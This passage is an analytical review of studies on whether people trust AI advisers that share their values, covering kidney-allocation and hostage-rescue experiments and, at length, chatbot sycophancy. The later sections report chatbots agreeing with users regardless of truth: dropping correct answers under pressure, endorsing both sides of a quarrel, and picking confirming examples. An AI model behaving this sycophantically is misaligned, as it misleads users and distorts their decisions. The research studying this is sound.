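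Agreement doesn't fully explain trust here either. In the dilemmas about killing, participants trusted advisers who rejected the sacrifice more than those who recommended it, even after the researchers controlled for participants' own views. Hicks and Lobato's participants similarly preferred scientists who put public health first, whether or not the participants did so themselves. People seem to want advisers who would be reluctant to kill, and this may be true even of some people who would do it themselves.

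### The same decision for different reasons

An AI adviser can give its reasons, so a study can separate sharing its decision from sharing the values behind it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a standard questionnaire, then showed each person advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas.

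In one dilemma, a user who ranks caring for others above achievement must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. The first chatbot recommends going to the party because being there shows care. The second recommends going because it will strengthen the user's reputation. The third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

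Park and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that people who want advice may value a recommendation that differs from their preferred decision but starts from their own values. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some of those who chose the third chatbot may have agreed with its recommendation. Shared reasons also made no clear difference between the two chatbots that recommended the same decision. A fourth chatbot that shared neither the person's decision nor their reasons would have helped to show whether people care about the reasons themselves.

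Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would do, and the preference for the third chatbot disappeared. They rejected all the chatbots in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message and 38% about letting one act for them. The consulting and acting tasks were identical, but the drafting tasks involved different situations. For acting, a chatbot that shared the person's decisions and reasons was no more popular than the others. People apparently want more than shared values before they hand over a decision, and a self-driving car takes over every driving decision.

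All of these studies rely on what people say about imaginary situations, and what they say may not predict whom they listen to. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice that a large language model had written about everyday dilemmas, and told some of them that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgments just as much when they thought it came from the AI. In a second study, they talked to a real language model set up to give either good or poor answers. Neither its performance nor how trustworthy people found it affected how much its moral advice persuaded them. Yokoi and Nakayachi's participants likewise rated cars that they would never have to ride in. They trusted a car less than a human driver, but we don't know which of the two they would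 choose for a real trip.

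## Hostage rescue and kidney allocation: agents matched to a person's values

In the studies of self-driving cars, participants knew only one choice each car made, so it was hard to say which value they shared with it. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman instead measured ten values of each participant and built five computer agents, ranging from one that expressed the participant's two highest-ranked values to one that expressed the two lowest. If shared values raise trust, people should trust the first agent most and the last one least.

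### Five agents from one profile

The 89 participants, whom the researchers found through university mailing lists, were 22 to 32 years old. Each filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten broad values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence and achievement. Participants read statements about each value and rated them from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not at all like me). Mehrotra and colleagues ranked each person's ten scores and cut the ranking into five pairs. One of their examples looks like this:

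| Agent | Values it voices | The person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | Security, self-direction | 1, 1 |
| B | Tradition, conformity | 2, 2 |
| C | Universalism, power | 2, 3 |
| D | Benevolence, hedonism | 4, 4 |
| E | Achievement, stimulation | 5, 6 |

Tradition, conformity and universalism all scored 2, but agent B had room for only two of them. The researchers asked the person to break such ties, and here universalism went to agent C. As a result, the agents are not evenly spaced. The values they voice have an average score of 1 for A, 2 for B, 2.5 for C, 4 for D and 5.5 for E, so this person should feel fairly close to the first three agents and far from the other two.

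The participant then had to rescue a hostage from a building in a marketplace. Every agent reported that it had searched the place and found traces of gunpowder, and recommended protective gear and a shield. Each then added advice that expressed its two values. For example, an agent that expressed security and self-direction said to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper over to the police, but left the choice of equipment and approach to the participant. The agents appeared one at a time in random order. After each one, participants used the items from the Zurich survey to rate how similar its values were to their own, and also rated how much they trusted it.

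The agents agreed on the facts and the gear, so they differed only in their stated values. Because none of them had to act, the experiment could not test whether an agent that talked about security would also put security first when acting.

### Why the matching failed

On average, participants rated agents B and C as more similar to themselves than agent A. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that their matching had not worked, dropped the five categories, and looked at whether people trusted an agent more when they felt it was similar to themselves, whichever values it had expressed.

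They did. Kendall's rank correlation between perceived similarity and trust was 0.46, which means that in a random pair of ratings with no ties on either score, the agent that seemed more similar was also more trusted about 73% of the time. In a regression, perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust, and predictions were typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. The 31% corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.56, weaker than Earle and Cvetkovich found for a nuclear waste agency but stronger than in the London experiment.

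Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the matching failed because the questionnaire measured what people value in general. Among participants who felt closer to agent B than to agent A, agent A had most often voiced self-direction, universalism or achievement, and agent B stimulation, benevolence or security. Someone may well rank independence above safety in life but care more about safety in a building that contains gunpowder. In Earle and Cvetkovich's terms, the agents voiced the participants' values but often not their salient ones.

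This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and only for the people whose ratings did not follow the intended pattern. It implies that a person's favorite agent should change with the situation, even if their value profile stays the same. Someone who preferred the security agent in the rescue might prefer the self-direction agent when planning a year abroad. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend trying several scenarios, which would test this.

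They also suggest that participants heard different values in the speeches from the ones intended. The three researchers who wrote the speeches needed three rounds to agree on them, so outsiders might well have disagreed too. For example, the sample speech for agent A starts by telling the participant to follow orders and protocol, which sounds like conformity, a value assigned to agent B.

Pairing self-direction with security may itself have made things worse, because Schwartz's theory treats some of the ten values as opposites. Park and colleagues set these two against each other in some of the dilemmas they designed to make values conflict. An agent that voices both has to tell people to follow the rules and to do as they like. Some participants may have found this wise and others evasive, but few would have recognized it as a clear statement of what they valued most.

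Park and colleagues, whose chatbots gave the same advice for different reasons, avoided both problems. Within each dilemma they compared only the two values at stake, so it didn't matter how the participant ranked the other eight. Only 18 of 200 dilemmas had two sides that clearly matched opposite values and met the researchers' other conditions. The researchers also had 42 people read the chatbots' replies without knowing what each was supposed to express, a check the hostage speeches did not go through. At least 85% of these readers' judgments had to identify the intended recommendation, and at least 85% the intended value. Readers who did not hold a value also had to recognize it about as often as those who did.

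### What the correlation leaves open

If the matching had worked, the experiment could have shown that similarity causes trust, because the researchers would have controlled which agent seemed most similar. Once they set the categories aside, they had only two ratings that the same person gave the same agent within a few minutes. As with the Zurich survey, we can't tell from these ratings which judgment came first or whether something else produced both. For example, a participant who thought an agent's advice was sensible could have rated it higher on both similarity and trust.

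Pooling the ratings is also a problem because each person rated five agents. If one student gives every agent 4 for both similarity and trust, and another gives every agent 2 for both, their pooled ratings are perfectly correlated, although neither student trusts any agent more than another. Some of the 0.46 could come from such differences between generous and strict raters. Comparing each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings would remove these differences.

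At the end, participants chose one agent to take into the building, and more than 72% chose the one they had rated highest for similarity and trust. This choice is closer to reliance than a rating is, but the rescue wasn't real, and choosing a different agent would have contradicted the ratings they had just given. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% said that the agent's advice was balanced. One participant chose agent A because it thought as he did and would therefore back his decisions, which suggests he wanted support more than advice.

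Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, controlled perceived similarity by leaving much less to interpretation. Their 116 participants completed a Schwartz questionnaire and then saw two charts, each showing their own value profile drawn over an adviser's. One adviser's profile was close to theirs and the other's was not. Half believed the advisers were AI systems, and half believed they were people. All the participants then imagined decisions in finance, health care and hiring, and said how willing they would be to consult each adviser and whose advice they would adopt.

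Participants preferred the adviser whose chart was more similar to their own. For willingness to consult, the average preference was 0.92 standard deviations above zero for AI advisers and 1.00 for human ones. For adopting advice, it was about 1.6 for both. These effects are very large, probably in part because the advisers differed only in their charts and the researchers excluded anyone who misread them. People asked to compare two advisers on one feature will tend to use that feature, so the experiment shows that perceived similarity can affect preferences, but not how much it matters when people also know something about an adviser's record.

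The preference appeared for questions of fact as well as questions of value, like the London students' preference for like-minded advisers on the risks of hang-gliding. For questions of value, it was weaker when the adviser was an AI. Li and Xu conclude that people are less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's. But they also suggest that questions of value remind people that an AI has no genuine values. If so, people who ignore its chart are being skeptical rather than careless. *Following AI or Humans?*, a report on research in progress, presents preliminary findings that people overrode rule-based ethical advice more often when it came from an AI than from a human, but did not do so with advice based on empathy. The researchers explain this by how similar people feel to the adviser.

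### Who gets the kidney

All of these participants said whom they would trust or consult. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, measured whether people changed their decisions. Participants faced dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. They were randomly assigned to get no AI recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar values.

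The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions, but when a person and the AI disagreed, the person was more likely to switch if the AI was the similar one. Both can be true if the dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. In an invented example, a woman decides 100 cases. A similar AI disagrees with her about 20 of them, and she changes her mind about 10. A dissimilar AI disagrees with her about 60, and she changes her mind about 18. The dissimilar AI changes more of her decisions, even though she switches in only 30% of their disagreements, compared with 50% for the similar AI.

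Even the higher rate of switching doesn't prove that she listens more to an AI that shares her values, because the two AIs disagree with her about different cases. An AI with her priorities will mostly disagree with her where those priorities only slightly favor one option. Suppose that 20 of the 100 cases are nearly toss-ups for her, and that when either AI disagrees with her, she switches to its answer in half of the toss-ups but only a fifth of the clear cases. The similar AI disagrees with her only about the 20 toss-ups, so she switches 10 times. The dissimilar AI disagrees about those 20 and 40 clear cases, so she switches 10 + 8 = 18 times. The totals and rates are the same as before, but this time she treats the two AIs identically. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the two AIs on the same cases, when those people were equally sure of their first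 answer.

Narayanan and colleagues also found that the higher rate of switching came from the values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not from people's perception that the AI was similar to them. This does not fit easily with the salient value similarity model, in which similarity has to be perceived to have an effect. The toss-up explanation fits well, because it does not require people to perceive any similarity. Alternatively, the recommendations may have reminded people of something they already cared about, such as a patient's young children, without making them think about what sort of adviser they had.

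### Machines that make human mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) found the same pattern for similarity in mistakes rather than in values. In the study, 305 people answered three kinds of questions, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years and whether a person in a photograph was over 21. The researchers used the answers to identify which questions people tend to get wrong, then designed three kinds of computer aid with the same overall accuracy. One kind erred on questions people usually get wrong, one on questions most people get right, and one at random.

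Another 596 people answered 50 such questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer, and then answered again. For the first 25 questions, they also learned whether their answer and the aid's were correct. The table shows how they responded.

| Where the aid makes mistakes | Disagreed with it at first | Switched when they disagreed | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong | Overall rise in agreement |
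|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people usually do | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% | 10 points |
| At random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% | 13 points |
| Where people are usually right | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% | 14 points |

The aid that erred as people do was the most persuasive when it disagreed with them, but it disagreed less than half as often as the aid that erred where people are right, so it changed their answers less overall. The kinds of questions on which it disagreed probably don't fully explain its greater persuasiveness, which remained about as large in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions. But the model didn't include how sure each person was, and someone who gives an unusual answer to an easy question may be guessing and so be quick to switch.

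People also found it harder to catch the mistakes of the aid that shared their weaknesses. When it was wrong, they switched to its answer an estimated 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the aid that erred where people are usually right. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report no evidence that changing the degree of similarity would help people tell good advice from bad, but their own estimates point to a difference. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice was 24 points for the least similar aid and 13 for the most similar one. The gap was wider for the least similar aid because it erred on questions that most people could answer themselves, while the most similar aid erred where they already had the wrong idea or none at all.

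These questions had correct answers, unlike the question of who deserves a kidney, so the result does not carry over directly to values. But it suggests that an adviser chosen for being like oneself is less able to point out what one has missed. A mother choosing a guardian for her child may have good reason to accept that drawback, since she can't be there to correct the guardian, but a doctor who wants a second opinion has less reason to, because she is asking in order to find her own mistakes.

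### Trusting one machine and relying on another

On five-point scales, people rated the aid that erred as they did about 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the one that erred where they were right. They also thought it about 6% more accurate, although the two were equally accurate and people had received feedback on every answer in the first half. Yet the less similar aid influenced their decisions more, and they were slightly more accurate with it, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

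In this experiment, the ratings agreed with one measure of reliance, how often people give way when they disagree with an adviser, but not with another, how much the adviser changes their decisions overall. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that a designer's choice of aid would depend on which of these matters. An aid similar to its users is better for getting an important piece of advice accepted, while a dissimilar one is better for influencing as many decisions as possible.

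In kidney allocation, the overall measure is the one that would determine which patients live. If ratings follow the same pattern there, a hospital might survey its staff, find that they had little trust in an AI with dissimilar values, and conclude that the AI could do little harm, even though it was changing more allocations than a trusted one would. Such dissimilarity is plausible, since language models that choose between patients depart sharply from human priorities.

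Ratings and reliance had already diverged in the London experiment and in the work of Landes and colleagues. The number of disagreements is another, mechanical reason for the gap, since an adviser that often disagrees with people has more chances to influence them, even if they don't rate it highly.

### When the machine tells people what they value

Matching an agent to a person's values requires a description of those values. In Li and Xu's experiment, participants saw theirs as a chart before they chose an adviser. After seeing such a profile from a machine, people might also come to resemble it.

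Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this at Duke University with a fictitious AI. Participants rated the importance of 14 features, such as race and wealth, in deciding who should get a donated kidney. None of the 14 concerned life expectancy or the patient's number of dependent children. The researchers then told some participants, chosen at random, that according to an AI model they cared more about life expectancy than dependents, and told others the reverse. All participants then chose between 20 pairs of patients, one with longer to live and the other with more dependents.

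The table shows how often, on average, participants chose the patient with longer to live. In the last experiment, some participants heard that the assessment came from a test by expert psychologists.

| What participants heard about themselves | "AI", 322-person experiment | "AI", 369-person experiment | "Expert psychologists", 369-person experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% | 40% |
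| They care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| They care more about dependents | 40% | 42% | 42% |

On a poster about the research, Chan and colleagues report that people favored patients with longer to live after the "AI" told them that they cared more about life expectancy. But in the article, this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the 322-person experiment and was weaker still in the 369-person experiment. The groups that heard nothing also differed by five points between the two experiments, as much as the AI's message seemed to add in the later one. The message about dependents had no reliable effect in either experiment. Only the psychologists' message about life expectancy clearly changed people's choices.

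An earlier experiment with 91 people found no effect. Participants had made ten decisions about kidneys before they received the assessment, so they may already have settled on a rule, such as always choosing the patient with children. If a false assessment has any influence, it is probably greatest on people who have not yet worked out what they think, and they might also be the people who most want help with a moral decision.

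The researchers asked some participants in the 322-person experiment whether they agreed with the assessment of their values right after showing it to them. Roughly seven in ten did, although the researchers had assigned it at random. So when people agree with a description of their values, that is poor evidence that the description is right. A company could tell its customers that they care about fairness above all, then offer them an assistant that it says does too. Many would probably believe both claims and think the assistant shared their values, even though no one had measured them.

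People who rejected the assessment usually chose against the priority it had assigned them. Those who denied caring more about dependents favored the patient with longer to live 81% of the time, while those who denied caring more about life expectancy favored that patient only 19% of the time. A simpler explanation than rebellion against the machine is that they already knew their own priorities, and so could tell that the assessment was wrong and which patient to choose.

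### Showing people the AI's values

If people rely more on an AI that seems to share their values, telling them about its values might change how much they use it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* with 149 people in India and the United States. They wrote short texts on subjects such as their favorite food or holiday while an AI suggested words. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had made by asking a language model 15 questions from an international survey of values. Others saw the same chart beside their own answers, and a control group saw no chart.

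The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that the AI had written. Seeing the AI's values reduced that share by 20% on average. They had expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce it most, because it would show the differences most clearly, but people added more of their own words only when they saw the AI's values alone.

Perhaps the comparison drew attention to the answers that people and the AI had in common, while the plain chart mainly reminded them that the AI had a point of view. Most of the suggestions were neutral toward the values in the chart, so they can't explain the drop. Similarly, the scientist in Elliott and colleagues' study gained no trust by naming a priority, even among people who shared it. In Li and Xu's experiment, participants had to choose between two advisers, so a chart that made one less attractive made the other more attractive.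 Gao and colleagues' participants had only one assistant, and they could respond to its values by writing more of the text themselves.

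## Chatbots that agree with the user

In Gao and colleagues' study, participants saw an assistant whose values stayed the same whoever was using it. A chatbot can also seem to share a user's values by agreeing with whatever the user says, even if it would have agreed as readily with the opposite. Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user whether or not this is warranted.

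Sycophancy takes several forms. A chatbot may give up a correct answer because the user doubts it, praise an essay because the user says she likes it, or tell a man who let down a friend that he did nothing wrong. These forms don't always occur together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the model GPT-5.4-mini with and without instructions to be strongly sycophantic. After repeated pressure from a user who backed a wrong answer, the model was right 60% of the time without the instructions and 9% with them. But even without the instructions, it gave kinder feedback on work that users said they liked, and the instructions did not increase this.

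### How training can produce agreement

Chatbots probably agree with users partly because of how companies train them. After a language model has learned to continue text, people compare pairs of its replies and pick the better one. The company trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

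If people like replies that take their side, the second model learns to score such replies higher. Even a slight preference could matter, because the adjustment pushes the chatbot toward whichever reply scores better. If raters chose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, a chatbot trained hard enough on their choices might agree far more often than that. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which people sometimes preferred agreeing replies that were no more truthful.

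Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list other possible causes. A model may process a user's guess as a request to confirm it, or continue along the same lines because that makes the conversation more coherent. They leave separating these causes to later research. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which rated agreement and flattery separately, reports no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy in newer models. Still, GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where a model that ignored those opinions would have agreed about half the time.

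### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines how a chatbot's agreement affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the three experiments and describes the methods more fully.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This alone doesn't prove that the models were adapting to the user, since a model that was consistently more lenient than Reddit would get the same result.

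Naveed and Fain used a better test, with 1,591 quarrels each described from both parties' points of view. In 25% of the quarrels, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not in the wrong. This rose to 63% when the researchers instructed it to be strongly sycophantic. Sometimes nobody is at fault, but the model and the quarrels were the same with and without the instructions, so the instructions caused the increase. Both parties to one of these quarrels could have come away believing that the chatbot shared their values.

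Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, which compared replies that endorsed a person's behavior with replies that condemned it:

- In one, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply from an AI, in either a warm or a machine-like style.
- In another, 801 people read the machine-like replies. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply.
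- In the last, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. They also rated the adviser. They rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an endorsement than after a condemnation. All the differences are statistically reliable.

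| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, human or AI adviser | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I should repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would use this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

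The replies affected participants' view of the quarrel more than their trust. They also affected what participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a condemnation, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Endorsement raised trust in the adviser's capability nearly as much as trust in its morality. The capability scale covered dependability and consistency, among other qualities, and one opinion about one quarrel is little evidence of either. Participants seem to have formed a general impression of the adviser, as Poortinga's respondents did of government agencies. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask whether the adviser seemed to share participants' values, so the experiments support the salient value similarity model only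 if participants took endorsement as a sign of shared values.

In the live chat, the endorsement was no evidence that the chatbot shared people's values, because the researchers had decided its verdict before anyone described a quarrel. It would have endorsed the other party just as warmly. Yet participants called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the condemning one. In the experiment that varied the adviser's identity, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more influenced by its endorsement.

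Participants trusted an adviser more if they believed it was human. For moral trust, this belief made a bigger difference (1.09 points) than endorsement. But an endorsement changed their view of the quarrel by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human or an AI, which matches Landes and colleagues' results on moral advice.

People rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to come back to them, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to make chatbots less sycophantic. That is plausible, but they measured intentions after a single conversation, and people don't always return to a service they say they would use again.

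### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues' table doesn't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it, because none of the replies was neutral. They had found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Other researchers have since added a condition between agreement and disagreement.

Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss three topics, such as a four-day workweek, with GPT-5.4-mini. Some talked to the ordinary version, and others to a mildly or strongly sycophantic one. A fourth group talked to an "objective" version, told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The objective version also scored lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored reliably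 higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

The objective version was the most accurate in separate tests, where it was right 82% of the time after repeated pressure. But Naveed and Fain didn't measure its accuracy in these conversations, so they can't conclude that people preferred wrong answers. They also didn't separate the effects of content and manner, and people may have rated the objective version lower because of its manner.

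*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar pattern among about 80 people who talked to a chatbot before a discussion with other people. Average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave a balanced view, 5.17 for one that reinforced the person's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but people trusted both clearly more than the opposing one. In both studies, people trusted a chatbot less if it disagreed with them, but extra agreement added little trust.

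Agreement by itself affects how people feel about a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one in five studies with 3,075 people. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers had the model write each neutral reply and then revise it to remove any approval. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so they differed mostly in whether they agreed with the user.

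In one of these studies, 391 people asked for advice on a personal problem. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validated (by 0.73), but did not find the information more useful. Naveed and Fain may have missed such differences because their ordinary chatbot was already agreeable.

In another study, 500 people talked briefly to an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. People may therefore enjoy agreement while knowing they would get better advice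 elsewhere.

Liking a chatbot could lead people to rely on it even if they don't trust its judgment more. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. People with the agreeing chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than for the neutral chatbot. People with the agreeing chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, and it is unclear whether they would grow or fade over months.

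### When agreement looks fake

A chatbot's agreement is more likely to seem genuine if the chatbot doesn't also compliment the user. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, ran an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own, and either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. Adapting its position made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased users' trust in it, but made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced their trust.

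One explanation is that a chatbot that adopts the user's view in a neutral tone seems persuaded by the user's argument, while one that also praises the user heavily seems eager to please. The neutral chatbot is more worrying because people are less likely to notice that it changes sides just as readily.

Too much agreement can lower trust, even without compliments. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the replies became more flattering. A study that compares only two levels of agreement can therefore find that agreement raises or lowers trust, depending on the levels chosen. Cheng and colleagues compared condemnation with a firm but fairly ordinary endorsement, which may be why trust went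 up.

People are also less likely to be misled by a chatbot's agreement when they can check the answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, one group used a chatbot that agreed with factual errors. That group relied on it only 58% of the time, and their reported trust fell, while the other group's rose. A man can't look up whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding, so a chatbot's agreement on such questions is harder to discredit.

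Friendliness without agreement seems to do little for trust. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts' recommendation. Some people got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, and some got explanations tailored to their job or hobbies. Neither warmth nor tailoring changed how much people trusted the assistant or how often they changed their decision. In every version, more than half of those who had approved the budget then rejected it.

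The warm and tailored versions were each about 7 points less persuasive than the plain one, on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. The version that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring didn't raise trust because the assistant never agreed with the user. This fits the salient value similarity model, since explaining flood risk in terms of football doesn't show what the assistant would protect first.

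Some users work out that a chatbot is flattering them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Stock phrases of praise made many users suspicious. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots or books, or noticed that it contradicted itself when they reworded a question. A few tested the chatbot by suggesting a business idea they knew was bad or by pretending to be someone else.

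These tests work because an honest adviser and a flatterer would respond to them differently. We can't tell from the forum how many people never become suspicious, because those people have no reason to post about it. Some users said they wanted affirmation, for example because they were isolated or recovering from trauma, so a chatbot that comforts them may be doing what they asked.

Noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used much the same questions as Cheng and colleagues, found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A user may thus see a chatbot as less trustworthy and still leave the conversation more certain that a quarrel with her brother was his fault.

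### Why careful reasoning doesn't help

Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who isn't vain about being right and who updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

In their analysis, a person has seen some evidence and formed a hypothesis, which she tells the chatbot. The chatbot then gives her examples, and she updates her belief in each possible hypothesis h:

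belief in h after the examples ∝ belief in h before × p(example 1 | h) × p(example 2 | h) × …

Here p(example | h) is the probability of seeing that example if h is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, the true hypothesis will predict them best in the long run, and she will come to believe it. If it chooses examples to fit the hypothesis she told it, that hypothesis will predict them best, and she will become more and more certain of it whether or not it is true.

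Batista and Griffiths also worked out that, on average across many such people, beliefs are no closer to the truth after talking to the chatbot than before. They assume that each person's hypothesis is drawn in proportion to how probable the first evidence makes it. If a fifth of the people held the true hypothesis at the start, about a fifth will hold it at the end, and the others will be more confident in their false ones.

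One experiment used an adapted version of a classic puzzle in which people have to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that the numbers rise by two. Suppose a woman thinks these two rules are equally likely and tells a chatbot her guess that the numbers rise by two. The chatbot then shows her 8-10-12.

There are 720 ordered sets of three different even numbers from 2 to 20, and only 8 of them rise by two. A chatbot that picked examples at random would always show her such a set if her rule were true, but only once in 90 times if the other rule were. Assuming the chatbot picked this way, she correctly multiplies her odds by 90 and becomes about 99% sure. But it picked 8-10-12 because the set fitted her guess, and would have done so under either rule, so the real likelihood ratio is 1.

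The 557 participants guessed a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received new numbers from a chatbot over three rounds. Every set of numbers was supposed to fit the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without telling them anything false.

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
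| With no instructions about choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot without instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. A chatbot told to make people feel intelligent, but not how to choose numbers, did no worse, with 11.8% of people finding the rule. The harm seems to come more from the choice of examples than from praise. Some of the differences are uncertain, including the one between confirming and contradicting people's guesses, and more people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. Most people in that group still didn't find the rule, but they learned that they hadn't.

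### Telling a mirror from an agent with similar values

People can make the same mistake about the chatbot itself. In the earlier example of a mother choosing a guardian, each agreement tripled the odds that a candidate shared her values. If she reasons the same way about a chatbot, five agreements would raise the odds that it shares her values from even to 243 to 1. But the tripling was based on candidates not knowing her views when they answered, and users usually tell a chatbot theirs.

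As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks a system questions with two possible answers. The system is either a mirror, which has no view of its own and adopts hers, or a similar system, which shares her values. Once the mirror knows her view, it agrees with her 95% of the time. The similar system agrees with her 90% of the time whatever she tells it, because even people with the same priorities sometimes differ. The table shows how much she learns when the system gives her real view as its answer.

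| What she does | Similar system gives her real view | Mirror gives her real view | Likelihood ratio for real similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| States her view | 90% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Withholds her view | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Pretends to hold the opposite view | 90% | 5% | 18 |

If she states her view first, an agreement is either no evidence about which kind of system she has or very slight evidence that it is the mirror. Five agreements in a row would lower her estimate that the system shares her values from 50% to only about 43%. The mirror can easily agree whatever its values are, so its agreement is as weak a sign as a swindler's profession of faith. A disagreement would be stronger evidence, since the similar system disagrees twice as often as the mirror. But she would also expect disagreement from a system with very different values, so a disagreement can't show by itself that the system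 shares hers.

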